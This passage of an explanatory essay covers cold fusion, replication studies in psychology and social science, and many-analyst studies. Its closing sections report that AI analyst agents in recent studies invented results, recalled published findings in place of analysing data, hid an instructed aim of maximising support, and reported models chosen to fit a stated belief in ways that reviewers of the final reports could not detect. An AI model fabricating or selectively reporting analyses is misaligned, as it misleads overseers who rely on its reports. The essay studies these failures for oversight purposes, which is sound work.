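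Supporters later proposed that fusion in palladium mostly produces helium-4 and that its energy passes into the metal as heat instead of leaving as a gamma ray. This proposal would explain the missing radiation, but it required that nuclei overcome their repulsion at room temperature, that a rare reaction become the usual one, and that the gamma ray disappear. The science writer Philip Ball (2019) called the original idea "a Russian doll of hypotheses" in MRS Bulletin.

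### Replications without a recipe

Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) describes how a couple of postdocs started Caltech's attempt for fun, and how it took over a nuclear astrophysics laboratory for months. On 1 May, Steven Koonin and Nathan Lewis presented Caltech's case against the claim to the American Physical Society. Lewis objected that hot spots in the cell could have distorted the temperature readings, that the palladium might have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that Fleischmann and Pons had not run enough control experiments. Beaudette, a supporter of cold fusion, acknowledges that MIT, Yale and the British laboratory Harwell also failed to find the effect.

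These failures were weaker evidence than they seemed. Messinger and colleagues point out that hardly any of the laboratories had a full recipe, because the paper that Fleischmann and Pons published in April left out or blurred how they had prepared the palladium and calibrated the cell. The effect was also sporadic by their own account. Peter Hagelstein of MIT, who works on theories of cold fusion, recalls that they reported heat from 10 to 20 per cent of their cathodes, whereas MIT's well-known failed replication tested only one. If each cathode works with probability p, the chance of at least one success among n cathodes is

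1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fifth of cathodes work, a laboratory would need to test 14 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one produce excess heat. If a tenth work, it would need 29. A single failure is therefore very weak evidence against cold fusion. However, occasional measurement errors would also make a minority of cathodes appear to produce heat, so a low success rate makes the positive results harder to trust too.

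John Bockris at Texas A&M University reported positive results in 1989, and Francesco Scaramuzzi's group in Italy reported neutrons and later heat. In 1996 Lonchampt and colleagues tried to copy the original apparatus exactly, and reported excess heat of up to 5 per cent below 70 °C, about 10 per cent between 70 and 99 °C, and up to 150 per cent at boiling. The largest excess came in the temperature range where they expected their largest errors, though they put those errors at no more than 1 per cent of the input power. Michael McKubre, who ran one of the largest cold fusion programmes, at SRI International, wrote in 2008 that he knew of no other exact copy.

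### The reviews of 1989 and 2004

In November 1989, a panel that the US Department of Energy had set up in April reported no convincing evidence that the reported heat would lead to a useful source of energy. It also wrote that room-temperature fusion "would be contrary to all understanding gained of nuclear reactions" in the previous half century. The panel advised against special funding but supported modest funding for careful experiments, especially ones using closed cells in which all the gas recombines, because these would remove the uncertainty about P(gas).

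The panel's co-chair Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, threatened to resign unless the report included his preamble. In it, he wrote that any good experiment that found nothing "can be discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons." The panel therefore could not say that all the claims had been proved or disproved. Messinger and colleagues point out that the panel, like the second vitamin D agent, had found no convincing evidence for an effect, which is different from finding convincing evidence against one.

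Fifteen years later, supporters persuaded the Department of Energy to look again. Nine scientists reviewed the evidence by post, and nine others heard a day of presentations. *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) records that they split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Doubters noted that the excess was often only a few per cent of the power supplied, so a calibration error could explain it. They also noted that a burst of extra power did not necessarily mean a net gain in energy over the whole experiment.

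Two-thirds of the reviewers who commented on whether nuclear reactions had occurred found the evidence inconclusive, one found it convincing and the rest were somewhat convinced. Some reviewers therefore accepted that there was excess heat, but not that nuclear reactions caused it. Helium-4 could have linked the heat to nuclear reactions, but supporters reported it in only five of 16 cells that seemed to produce excess heat. The amounts were close to background levels, and air leaking into the apparatus also contains helium. Most reviewers, including those who accepted the heat, said the effects were not repeatable.

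A single vote on "cold fusion" would have hidden the difference between these verdicts. Nearly all the reviewers also agreed that agencies should consider well-designed proposals for individual experiments, so even those who rejected the claim thought some of it was worth testing.

### When is a new condition an excuse?

In December 1993 Scaramuzzi told physicists in Rome that American and Japanese groups had found a threshold in the loading, the ratio of deuterium atoms to palladium atoms. He said cells never produced excess heat below a loading of 0.85 and almost always did above it. Supporters argued that few laboratories had reached that loading in 1989, so their failures had not tested the claim.

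Adding a condition after a failure can be legitimate, because experiments often depend on things that nobody has noticed yet. Psychologists likewise appeal to hidden differences between studies. But people need to be able to check the condition without using the disputed result. If the only sign of a well-prepared cathode is that it gives off heat, the experimenter's regress has returned. The condition should also predict which of the next experiments will work, so that it can turn out to be wrong.

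At first, the loading threshold looked like a discovery by this standard. Experimenters can measure loading separately from heat, for example by using X-rays to see how far the metal has expanded. The threshold was also a risky prediction, because a series of highly loaded cells that produced no excess heat would have counted against it.

But later results did not support it. In 2004 supporters told the Department of Energy that they could reproduce the heat at will under the right conditions, and most reviewers disagreed. In 2010 Chubb wrote in *Cold fusion and reproducibility* that the reasons for the early difficulties were now well understood. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013) summarised about eight years of work in which a US Navy laboratory had occasionally seen large excess heat. Fewer than 6 per cent of its electrochemical experiments reproduced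 the effect, and the researchers could not find what triggered it.

High loading may still be necessary, but these results suggest that it isn't enough. If supporters blame the failure of highly loaded cells on some further, unidentified condition, they are making an excuse, at least until somebody identifies it. An AI agent defending a failed claim could suggest plausible conditions much faster than a laboratory could test them. Before accepting such an explanation, an overseer could ask the agent to name one condition, say how to measure it and predict the next result.

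### Google's re-examination

In 2015 Google convened about 30 researchers from several universities and a national laboratory to retest cold fusion claims. *Google funds cold fusion research results still negative* puts the cost at about $10 million. The group worked privately, reviewed its results internally and published them in Nature in 2019. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, reported no evidence of cold fusion.

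One team tested claims that nickel powder heated with a hydrogen-rich compound gives off more than 10 per cent extra heat. It built calorimeters that could work at up to 1,200 °C, typically ran each set of conditions in four of them, and ran controls before and after each sample. Over 16 months it tested 420 samples, and the heat output matched the energy input to within about 8 per cent. This is strong evidence against the claim under the conditions tested, but an excess of 2 or 3 per cent would have been too small to detect reliably.

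Another team tested a claim from Los Alamos National Laboratory that pulses of deuterium plasma could produce tritium in palladium. The team bombarded palladium wires for periods of hours to weeks. The apparatus detected neutrons from ordinary fusion, which showed that it could register real reactions, but the team found no sign of extra tritium in the wires.

The work on loading was less conclusive. McKubre's group at SRI had reported heat only above a loading ratio of 0.875. The Google-funded researchers tested palladium electrodes in water-based cells, and almost all stayed below that ratio, although one reached 0.96. The researchers also found errors in earlier calibrations that would have made loading look higher than it was, and a common electrical method gave different results from X-ray measurements of the same samples. Some earlier experimenters may therefore have been wrong about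 whether their cells had passed the threshold.

As a result, the programme left the best-known version of the claim largely untested. Nobody in it could keep palladium above the threshold steadily enough to find out whether it produced heat. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia and one of the programme's leaders, told Discover in *What Is Cold Fusion?* that such a system is unstable and hard to hold in a steady state for reliable measurements. The group concluded that scepticism was justified but that dismissing cold fusion in 1989 might have been premature. Both conclusions can be true, because an experiment that never reaches the required conditions doesn't make the claim more likely.

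### What the 2025 experiment showed

In August 2025 Berlinguette's group reported in *Nature* that electrochemistry could increase the rate of fusion in palladium. The group's apparatus, the Thunderbird Reactor, fires deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target. Some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal, and a detector counts the neutrons. Berlinguette explains in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that the count rose as deuterium built up in the target and then levelled off. When the researchers switched on an electrochemical cell that pushed more deuterium in from the other side, the count rose by another 15 per cent.

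The University of British Columbia's *35 years after the original claim of “cold fusion”* (2025) describes the Thunderbird Reactor, for which the claims are very different from those Fleischmann and Pons made in Utah. They said that electrolysis alone had started fusion, inferred this mainly from heat and presented it as a source of energy. In the Thunderbird Reactor, an ion beam starts the fusion and electrolysis only adds to it. The evidence is neutrons, which physicists already accept as a sign of fusion. The device also consumes far more energy than it produces. Nature Asia gives its output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input.

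The increase may not require new physics either, since a target with more deuterium gives the beam more nuclei to hit. Jennifer Dionne of Stanford University told Physics World that people could see the result as entirely obvious or as the opposite of what they would expect (*Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025). The experiment therefore does not vindicate the 1989 claim. It belongs to a line of ion-beam research that the 2004 reviewers generally viewed favourably, though many thought it somewhat peripheral to cold fusion.

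Electrons in a metal partly cancel the repulsion between nuclei, which makes fusion easier, but some experiments find more fusion than this effect should allow. *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (2025) reports that fusion rates in metal targets levelled off at energies below 2,500 electronvolts, where physicists expected them to keep falling. The cause may be the electrons, defects in the metal or an undiscovered nuclear resonance. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) proposes a way to measure the rate at ordinary temperatures, which is closer to what people argued about in 1989. A higher rate than expected would be interesting physics even if it were far too low to warm a cell.

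### Did reputation keep people from looking?

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote *Gatekeeping*, argues that cold fusion fell into a "reputation trap". Scientists who took it seriously risked being treated as cranks, so few looked at the evidence, and the lack of interest from respected scientists then seemed to confirm that there was nothing to find. Price adds that wrongly dismissing a source of cheap, clean energy would be a great loss, so even weak evidence should have been enough to justify further research. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) applies the same reasoning to warnings about catastrophic technological risks.

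There is evidence for the trap. In March 1990 an editor at Nature asked in print whether "unrestrained mockery" might have ended cold fusion sooner. The physicist Robert Duncan examined an Israeli laboratory's work for the television programme 60 Minutes in 2009 and concluded that the excess heat was real. He later said that an angry Ivy League professor phoned him and refused to go through the data. Goodstein, in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (1994), writes that the senior physicists at Scaramuzzi's talk in Rome listened politely but did not take in what he said.

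Critics answer that the claim was so improbable that ignoring it was reasonable. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), replied to Price that the missing gamma rays alone put the claim in strong doubt. Bayes' rule makes the reasoning explicit:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

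Suppose that the odds of room-temperature fusion were one in a million before 1989, and that the reported heat was a hundred times as likely if fusion was real as if it was not. After the report, the odds would still be one in 10,000. A physicist could therefore reject the claim without finding the mistake in the calorimetry.

This justifies disbelief, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should have run more tests. At odds of one in 10,000, a decisive $10 million experiment would be worth funding if success were worth more than $100 billion, which is plausible for a new source of energy. But the same argument would support testing many other unlikely energy devices, and it depends on odds that nobody can measure. Modest funding for a few well-controlled experiments, as both government reviews suggested, seems sensible, though mockery made that funding harder to get.

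Reputation also can't explain everything that followed. The 1993 conference in Hawaii drew 250 scientists and more than 150 papers, and research continued for decades in the United States, Japan and Italy. In 2022 a US government agency, ARPA-E, offered about $10 million to eight projects and prioritised detecting nuclear radiation over measuring heat. Yet no group has produced an experiment that sceptics can repeat on demand. Those decades without a repeatable experiment are better evidence against the original claim than the hurried, failed attempts to replicate it in 1989. Isolation also weakened the positive results, because researchers who felt under siege were reluctant to criticise one another, as Goodstein observed.

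### What a grader would learn from this case

Suppose a developer trains an AI grader on thousands of papers, each labelled with whether scientists came to accept its main claim. Nearly every paper about heat from palladium and deuterium would be labelled "rejected". The grader could predict nearly all of those labels by recognising the topic, without learning anything about calorimetry or neutrons. It might then reject the 2025 paper, which uses the same metal and kind of cell but makes a much more modest claim with better evidence.

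Testing the grader on more papers wouldn't reveal the problem if the same community labeled them. If scientists had been wrong about cold fusion, a grader that repeated their mistake would get a perfect score. The developer could learn more by altering the papers. Removing a paper's control experiments, or replacing a working neutron detector with an uncalibrated one, should lower its grade. If those changes don't affect the grade, but changing "palladium" to "nickel" raises it, the grader has learned cold fusion's reputation rather than scientists' reasons for rejecting it.

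## Who decides whether a replication has succeeded?

Many psychology experiments need only volunteers and a questionnaire or computer task, so they are easier to repeat than cold fusion experiments were. But a second experiment almost never gives exactly the same number as the first, so somebody has to decide how close the two must be for the replication to count as a success. An overseer who checks an AI system's claim by rerunning the study will have to make the same decision.

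Replication means running a study again with new data, while reproduction means obtaining the published result again from the same data and methods. In the early 2010s many psychologists came to doubt that their field's published findings would replicate, a concern that became known as the replication crisis. Studies were often small, journals preferred positive results, and researchers could try several analyses and report the one that worked.

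### One hundred psychology studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the results of 270 researchers repeating 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to review their plans, and registered the plans publicly before collecting data.

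Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 replications should have reached statistical significance, which by convention means that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than one time in 20. Only 35 of the 97 (36 per cent) did so in the original direction.

The collaboration tried other criteria. The original effect lay inside the replication's 95% confidence interval in 47 per cent of cases. When the researchers pooled each original study with its replication, 68 per cent of the combined estimates differed significantly from zero. When asked, 39 per cent of the teams said they had replicated the original effect.

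Many studies failed by any of these criteria. The average correlation fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Findings with strong original evidence did better. Replications were significant for 63 per cent of findings with an original p-value below 0.001, compared with two of the 11 with an original p-value above 0.04. The expertise of the original and replicating teams made little difference.

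### One effect, several verdicts

Suppose a psychologist reports that a short writing exercise raises exam marks by 0.50 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.20. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.11 to 0.89. A second team repeats the study with many more students and finds an effect of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.36.

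The second result is significant and in the same direction, so by that criterion the replication succeeded. But the original 0.50 lies outside the new interval, so by the interval criterion it failed. To pool the studies, a statistician weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error:

pooled effect = (0.50/0.20² + 0.20/0.08²) ÷ (1/0.20² + 1/0.08²) ≈ 0.24

The pooled standard error is about 0.07, so the combined effect is clearly above zero. The statistician could also test whether the two studies conflict. They differ by 0.30, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.20² + 0.08²), or about 0.22, so chance could easily explain the gap.

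If the second team had instead tested far fewer students and found 0.15 with a standard error of 0.20, the first two verdicts would be reversed:

| Criterion | Large replication (0.20, standard error 0.08) | Small replication (0.15, standard error 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, same direction | Success | Failure |
| Original effect inside the replication's interval | Failure | Success |
| Pooled effect differs from zero | Success | Success |
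| Difference between studies within chance | Success | Success |

A psychologist testing a theory may only need to know whether the exercise has any effect, which the first criterion tests. A school deciding whether to pay for the exercise needs to know whether the effect is as large as reported. The interval criterion is a poor test of this, because a small, imprecise replication has a wider interval and so passes more easily. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, advise against using the interval criterion at all.

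Pooling has a different fault in that it treats the original estimate as unbiased, although journals mostly publish significant results, which tend to overstate effects. Van Aert and his co-authors calculated that when the true effect is zero but the original study was significant, ordinary pooling wrongly detects an effect 73 per cent of the time in the worst case they examined. The Open Science Collaboration's figure of 68 per cent is therefore probably too high, and the collaboration itself gave it only on the assumption that the original results were unbiased.

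### The critique of 2016

In March 2016, Daniel Gilbert, Gary King, Stephen Pettigrew and Timothy Wilson argued in *Science* that the Open Science Collaboration had not shown that psychology findings replicate poorly, and that its data were even consistent with a high replication rate.

Critics objected that some replications differed greatly from the originals. In one case, the original researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The critics also pointed out that the original researchers had endorsed only 69 per cent of the replication plans beforehand. By the interval criterion, about 60 per cent of the endorsed replications succeeded, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

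Their other main objection concerned statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. The collaboration had repeated each study only once. In an earlier project called Many Labs, about 36 groups of participants each took part in replications of the same 13 effects, and the pooled data supported 85 per cent of the effects. When Gilbert and his colleagues treated each group's result as a separate replication, only 34 per cent fell inside the original study's confidence interval. They concluded that the collaboration's method would have made even Many Labs look like a failure.

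That comparison changes the criterion as well as the sample size. The 85 per cent is the share of effects that the pooled data supported, whereas the 34 per cent is the share of results close to the original in size. Some of the Many Labs effects were much larger than the originals, and those also count as failures under the interval criterion.

Members of the collaboration replied in the same issue. They argued that the critics had misinterpreted confidence intervals and drawn causal conclusions from a correlation. Authors who doubted their own finding might have been less willing to endorse a replication, so the unendorsed replications may have failed because the original findings were weaker. They concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings, and that neither was yet justified.

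### Do hidden differences explain the failures?

When a replication fails, either the original finding or the new setting could be at fault, which is an example of Duhem's problem. The explanation that the studies differed needs a separate test, as the loading threshold in cold fusion did. Psychologists ran such a test by repeating the same studies in many places.

Many Labs 2, published in 2018, tested 28 findings on 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Fifteen replicated by the significance criterion, and those that failed mostly failed everywhere. If hidden differences in setting explained the failures, those findings should still have appeared in some places. Eleven of the 28 varied between samples by more than chance would predict, but most of those were among the largest effects, and only one had an overall effect near zero.

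Many Labs 5 tested the critics' explanation more directly. Its researchers took ten of the 2015 replications whose designs had worried the original authors and revised those designs after expert review. Several laboratories then ran both the old and revised versions, with a median of about 1,280 participants per finding. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. This is strong evidence that poor designs did not cause most of those ten failures, though a hidden difference could still explain a particular failure elsewhere.

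### SCORE

A much larger project, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), began in 2019 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated much of the work, summarises the results in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The project's 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. The papers covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology.

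Researchers tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers. They got at least approximately the published result for 74 per cent, and precisely that result for 54 per cent. The rate of precise reproduction was 77 per cent when the original authors had shared both data and code, and 11 per cent when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. They could find data for only 24 per cent of the 600 papers they checked.

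More recent papers have similar problems. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe an effort to reproduce 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. Teams fully reproduced 58 per cent when they started from the authors' final dataset, but 28 per cent when they started from the raw data, because they also had to repeat the cleaning and exclusions. An overseer who asks an AI agent only for its final dataset would miss errors at those earlier stages.

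SCORE also measured robustness, meaning whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar answer. Across 100 papers, 74 per cent of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, though only 34 per cent gave nearly the same effect size.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. By the significance criterion, 49 per cent of papers replicated, after weighting for papers with several claims. About 40 per cent showed no significant effect, and 10 per cent showed one in a different pattern from the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Replication rates ranged from 42.5 per cent in economics to 63 per cent in education, but education had only 13 papers, and chance could explain the differences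 between fields.

The researchers then applied 13 criteria of success and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Pooling the original and replication results gave the highest rate, as it had in 2015. Checking whether the original effect lay inside the replication's confidence interval gave the lowest. SCORE's papers did better than the 2015 psychology studies by statistical significance (49 per cent against 36) but worse by the interval criterion (29 per cent against 47). Sample size probably explains part of this reversal. SCORE's replications typically had more than twice as many participants as the originals, which narrowed their intervals, while the 2015 replications were only slightly larger than the originals.

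Asking experts did not remove the need to choose a criterion. When SCORE's researchers judged for themselves whether a claim had replicated, their answers almost perfectly matched the significance test, with a correlation of 0.98. Tyner and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have judged differently.

People can also disagree about whether a study counts as a replication at all. Suppose a researcher wants to repeat a 2009 study that used President Obama to test Americans' political behaviour. She could use Obama again, or whoever is president now. Tyner and colleagues explain that the right choice depends on which features of the original matter to the claim, so the researcher has to rely on a theory that may be wrong.

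For many claims, the evidence is too weak to support a verdict. Van Aert and colleagues reanalysed 211 pairs of original and replication studies from SCORE, correcting for the selection of original studies with statistically significant results. For each pair, they estimated the probability that the true effect was zero, small, medium or large. In 23 per cent of pairs, none of the four possibilities reached a probability of 75 per cent. In such cases, an overseer who must choose between "replicated" and "failed" would have to guess.

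### Predicting which claims will replicate

Replications are slow and expensive, so DARPA wanted a quicker way to estimate which claims would hold up. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) tested two ways of collecting human forecasts for 3,000 papers. In one, people traded assets linked to replication outcomes, and the market price served as the forecast. In the other, groups discussed each claim and gave estimates, which researchers then combined.

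The researchers checked both methods against 37 replications. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, each method ranked the replicated claim higher about 76 per cent of the time. As yes-or-no forecasts, the markets were right in 73 per cent of cases and the groups in 68 per cent. The Center for Open Science gives 76 and 78 per cent, the figures for each method's best-performing metric. With only 37 replications, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

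The three AI systems described in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) did worse. They were built to predict the experts' assessments and matched them modestly, but they could not predict which claims would replicate.

The centre then ran a public competition, in which teams used automated methods to give each claim a probability p of replicating. It scored them with the Brier score, the average of

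(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50 per cent every time gets 0.25. In the first round, none of ten teams beat that. In the second, all 15 did. In the third, according to the Center for Open Science, only eight of 15 did. The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different project, and the models were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. It had only 41 claims, however, so it is weak evidence about how well the methods transfer to new fields.

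These comparisons use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so the results look better than an overseer could expect in practice. Even so, the later models had some predictive skill. In the third round, 61 per cent of the claims in the top fifth of predictions replicated, compared with 29 per cent in the bottom fifth, which could help an overseer decide which claims to check first. But the Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research. Brian Nosek, the centre's director and a leader of SCORE, told The New York Times (2026) that AI prediction had picked up some signal but would need to be "a lot more accurate" before anyone used it alone.

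### What can an overseer infer from a replication rate?

If an overseer knew nothing about a new claim except that it resembled those in SCORE, 49 per cent would be a reasonable estimate of its chance of replicating by the significance criterion. The overseer could then adjust the estimate, for instance by raising it if the original evidence was very strong. But SCORE's papers came from human researchers and had passed peer review at well-known journals. If an AI agent tried 50 analyses and reported the best one, its claim would belong to a different population, whose replication rate nobody has measured.

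The rate is also not the share of claims that are true. Let t be the share of claims with a real effect and W the chance that a replication detects a real effect. A claim with no real effect still has about a 2.5 per cent chance of a significant result in the right direction, so the expected replication rate R is

R = tW + 0.025(1 − t)

SCORE's replications were large enough to detect almost any effect of the size originally reported. If real effects were that large, W would be close to 1, and a replication rate of 49 per cent would mean that about 48 per cent of the claims were real. But if every real effect were a correlation of 0.10, the median in the replications, a replication with SCORE's median of 545 participants would detect it only about 65 per cent of the time. The same replication rate would then mean that about 75 per cent of the claims were real.

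Even an actual replication does not settle whether a single claim is true. The Open Science Collaboration asked how many of its 100 effects it had established as true and how many as false, and answered "Zero" to both. A failure can be due to chance or to an unnoticed difference in method, and a success can repeat the original study's mistake. If the AI agent from the dementia example analysed another 200,000 health records and again found a 12 per cent lower risk, the claim would have replicated by every criterion in the table above, but the second epidemiologist's objection about unrecorded differences between patients would still apply.

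## What happens when many analysts test one claim on the same data?

In a many-analyst study, independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data, and each chooses a method. Unlike in a replication, nobody collects new data, so chance differences between samples can't explain why the analysts' answers differ. The answers must differ because of the analysts' choices or mistakes. AI agents have made such studies cheap enough that an overseer could run one on a single claim.

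### Three studies with human teams

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn et al. (2018) asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means that the odds of a red card are the same for both groups. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against players with dark skin, and nine found no significant relationship. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors an analyst adjusts for.

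Some of this spread came from ambiguity in the question. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and argued that the teams had understood the question differently. The results varied much less once the question was precise.

Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. In a random sample of 20 of the teams, about 22 per cent of the models gave a significant negative effect, 19 per cent gave a significant positive one, and the rest gave no significant effect. The share of a team's results that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third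 of the variation in the teams' written conclusions.

In finance, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a market works. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the estimates varied between teams by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. Menkveld's group called the spread between teams the "nonstandard error". If it is as large as the ordinary standard error and independent of it, the combined error is √2, or about 1.4, times the standard error that a single team would report. This calculation assumes that every team's method is equally good, and an overseer may have reason to reject that assumption.

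The finance study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. One analyst can see the effect of analytical choices with less work by listing the defensible options at each step and running every combination. Three outcome measures, four sets of covariates, two statistical models and two samples give 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 specifications, each a complete set of analytical choices. A specification curve is a chart that orders the 48 estimates from lowest to highest and marks under each one the choices that produced it. A reader can see whether most specifications agree, and which choice separates the high estimates from the low ones. But the chart includes only the options that the analyst thought of.

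### Replacing the teams with AI agents

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a many-analyst study in which agents built on four language models analysed a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, US election surveys covering television news and political views, and the red-card data. The researchers fixed in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate, so that agents couldn't disagree merely by answering different questions. A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run, including code and output, and passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67 per cent). The audit was necessary because in early trials some agents had invented their results, and others had recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data.

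The results of the runs that passed still varied, and on the television question even the direction of the effect differed. The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. Some agents had neutral instructions, some were told to treat the hypothesis as implausible or as plausible, and some were told to search for analyses that supported it. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs in which the agent judged the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest search instruction than under the sceptical instruction.

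That range reflects the agents' instructions as well as their beliefs. The strongest instruction was to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and to keep this aim out of the report. Agents that merely had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of the hypothesis differed only modestly.

The 66-point difference came from the randomised trial. Random assignment, which the second epidemiologist wanted for the blood-pressure drug, doesn't remove the analyst's choices. Someone analysing the programming trial still has to decide how to handle completion times of zero, what to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty.

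The auditor rejected more than half the runs that had search instructions, compared with 21 to 23 per cent of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap between attitudes but did not close it. The auditor also needed to see everything the agent had done, which a reader of the final report could not.

### Opposed beliefs, opposed findings

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief stated in the prompt could be enough to sway an AI agent's analysis. They chose four questions on which published findings conflict: the effects of immigration on support for welfare, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 the opposing belief. For example, half the immigration agents had a prompt describing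 a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration weakens support for welfare. The researchers asked every agent for a rigorous analysis and did not ask for a particular result.

In each of ten rounds, every agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and planned the next ten. It then chose one of its 100 models to report. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates of how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point differed by 0.020, or two percentage points. When George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed Breznau's study of human teams, they found a similar gap of 0.028 between teams for and against immigration. The gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times as large for the agents as for the human teams.

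Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. The gap shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear, so the agents could reach opposing findings from data that contained no effect.

The logs show that the two groups got almost the same average results in the first round. The gap grew as they chose new models, and grew again when they picked one to report. Two agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a sign that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate, and planned to adjust for them. That suspicion was reasonable, but an agent that applies it only to unwelcome results will end up with a biased selection of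 results.

The choice of immigration measure affected the results most. Models that used the stock of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative effects, while models that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used flows more often, and stocks less often, than the anti-immigration agents did.

### What the reviewers could see

Most of the individual reports passed review. A revising agent first checked the code behind each report and repaired faults in how it calculated uncertainty. An AI reviewer from a different company then passed 137 of the 160 reports (86 per cent) as free of major methodological errors. Miao and colleagues also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics judge each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them (78 per cent). All the reviewers worked from a summary about as detailed as a published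 paper and did not see the 99 models that each agent had left out.

The pass rates are weak evidence that the reports were sound. The human reviewers often disagreed, scoring 0.30 on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and gives 1 for perfect agreement. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, but a reviewer that passed every report would have matched it on 31.

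The reviewers were also told not to fail an analysis for a limitation that any reasonable analysis of the same data would share. This rule makes sense for comparing analyses, but it would have excluded the second epidemiologist's objection to the dementia report, because that objection applies to every possible analysis of those health records.

The study shows that reviewing reports one at a time is a poor defence against selective reporting. Agents with opposing beliefs passed review at rates that did not differ significantly, so an overseer could not have used pass rates to decide which side to trust. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so producing another report is easy.

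### Why a stated belief did not always matter

Alizadeh and colleagues gave Breznau's immigration question to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times under each set of instructions. When the instructions added that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimate barely changed, moving from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs in which the agent concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases that chance could easily explain.

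This appears to contradict Miao and colleagues' result, but the experiments differed in several ways. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents with an anti-immigration belief to agents with none. If agents without a stated belief fall halfway between the two sides, the second comparison would show only half the gap even if beliefs had the same effect in both experiments.

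The two groups also used different models. Miao and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Alizadeh and colleagues used the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. More capable models may be harder to sway, but neither group tested this. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they repeated their experiment with Codex running GPT-5.4, so their result is not limited to Anthropic's models.

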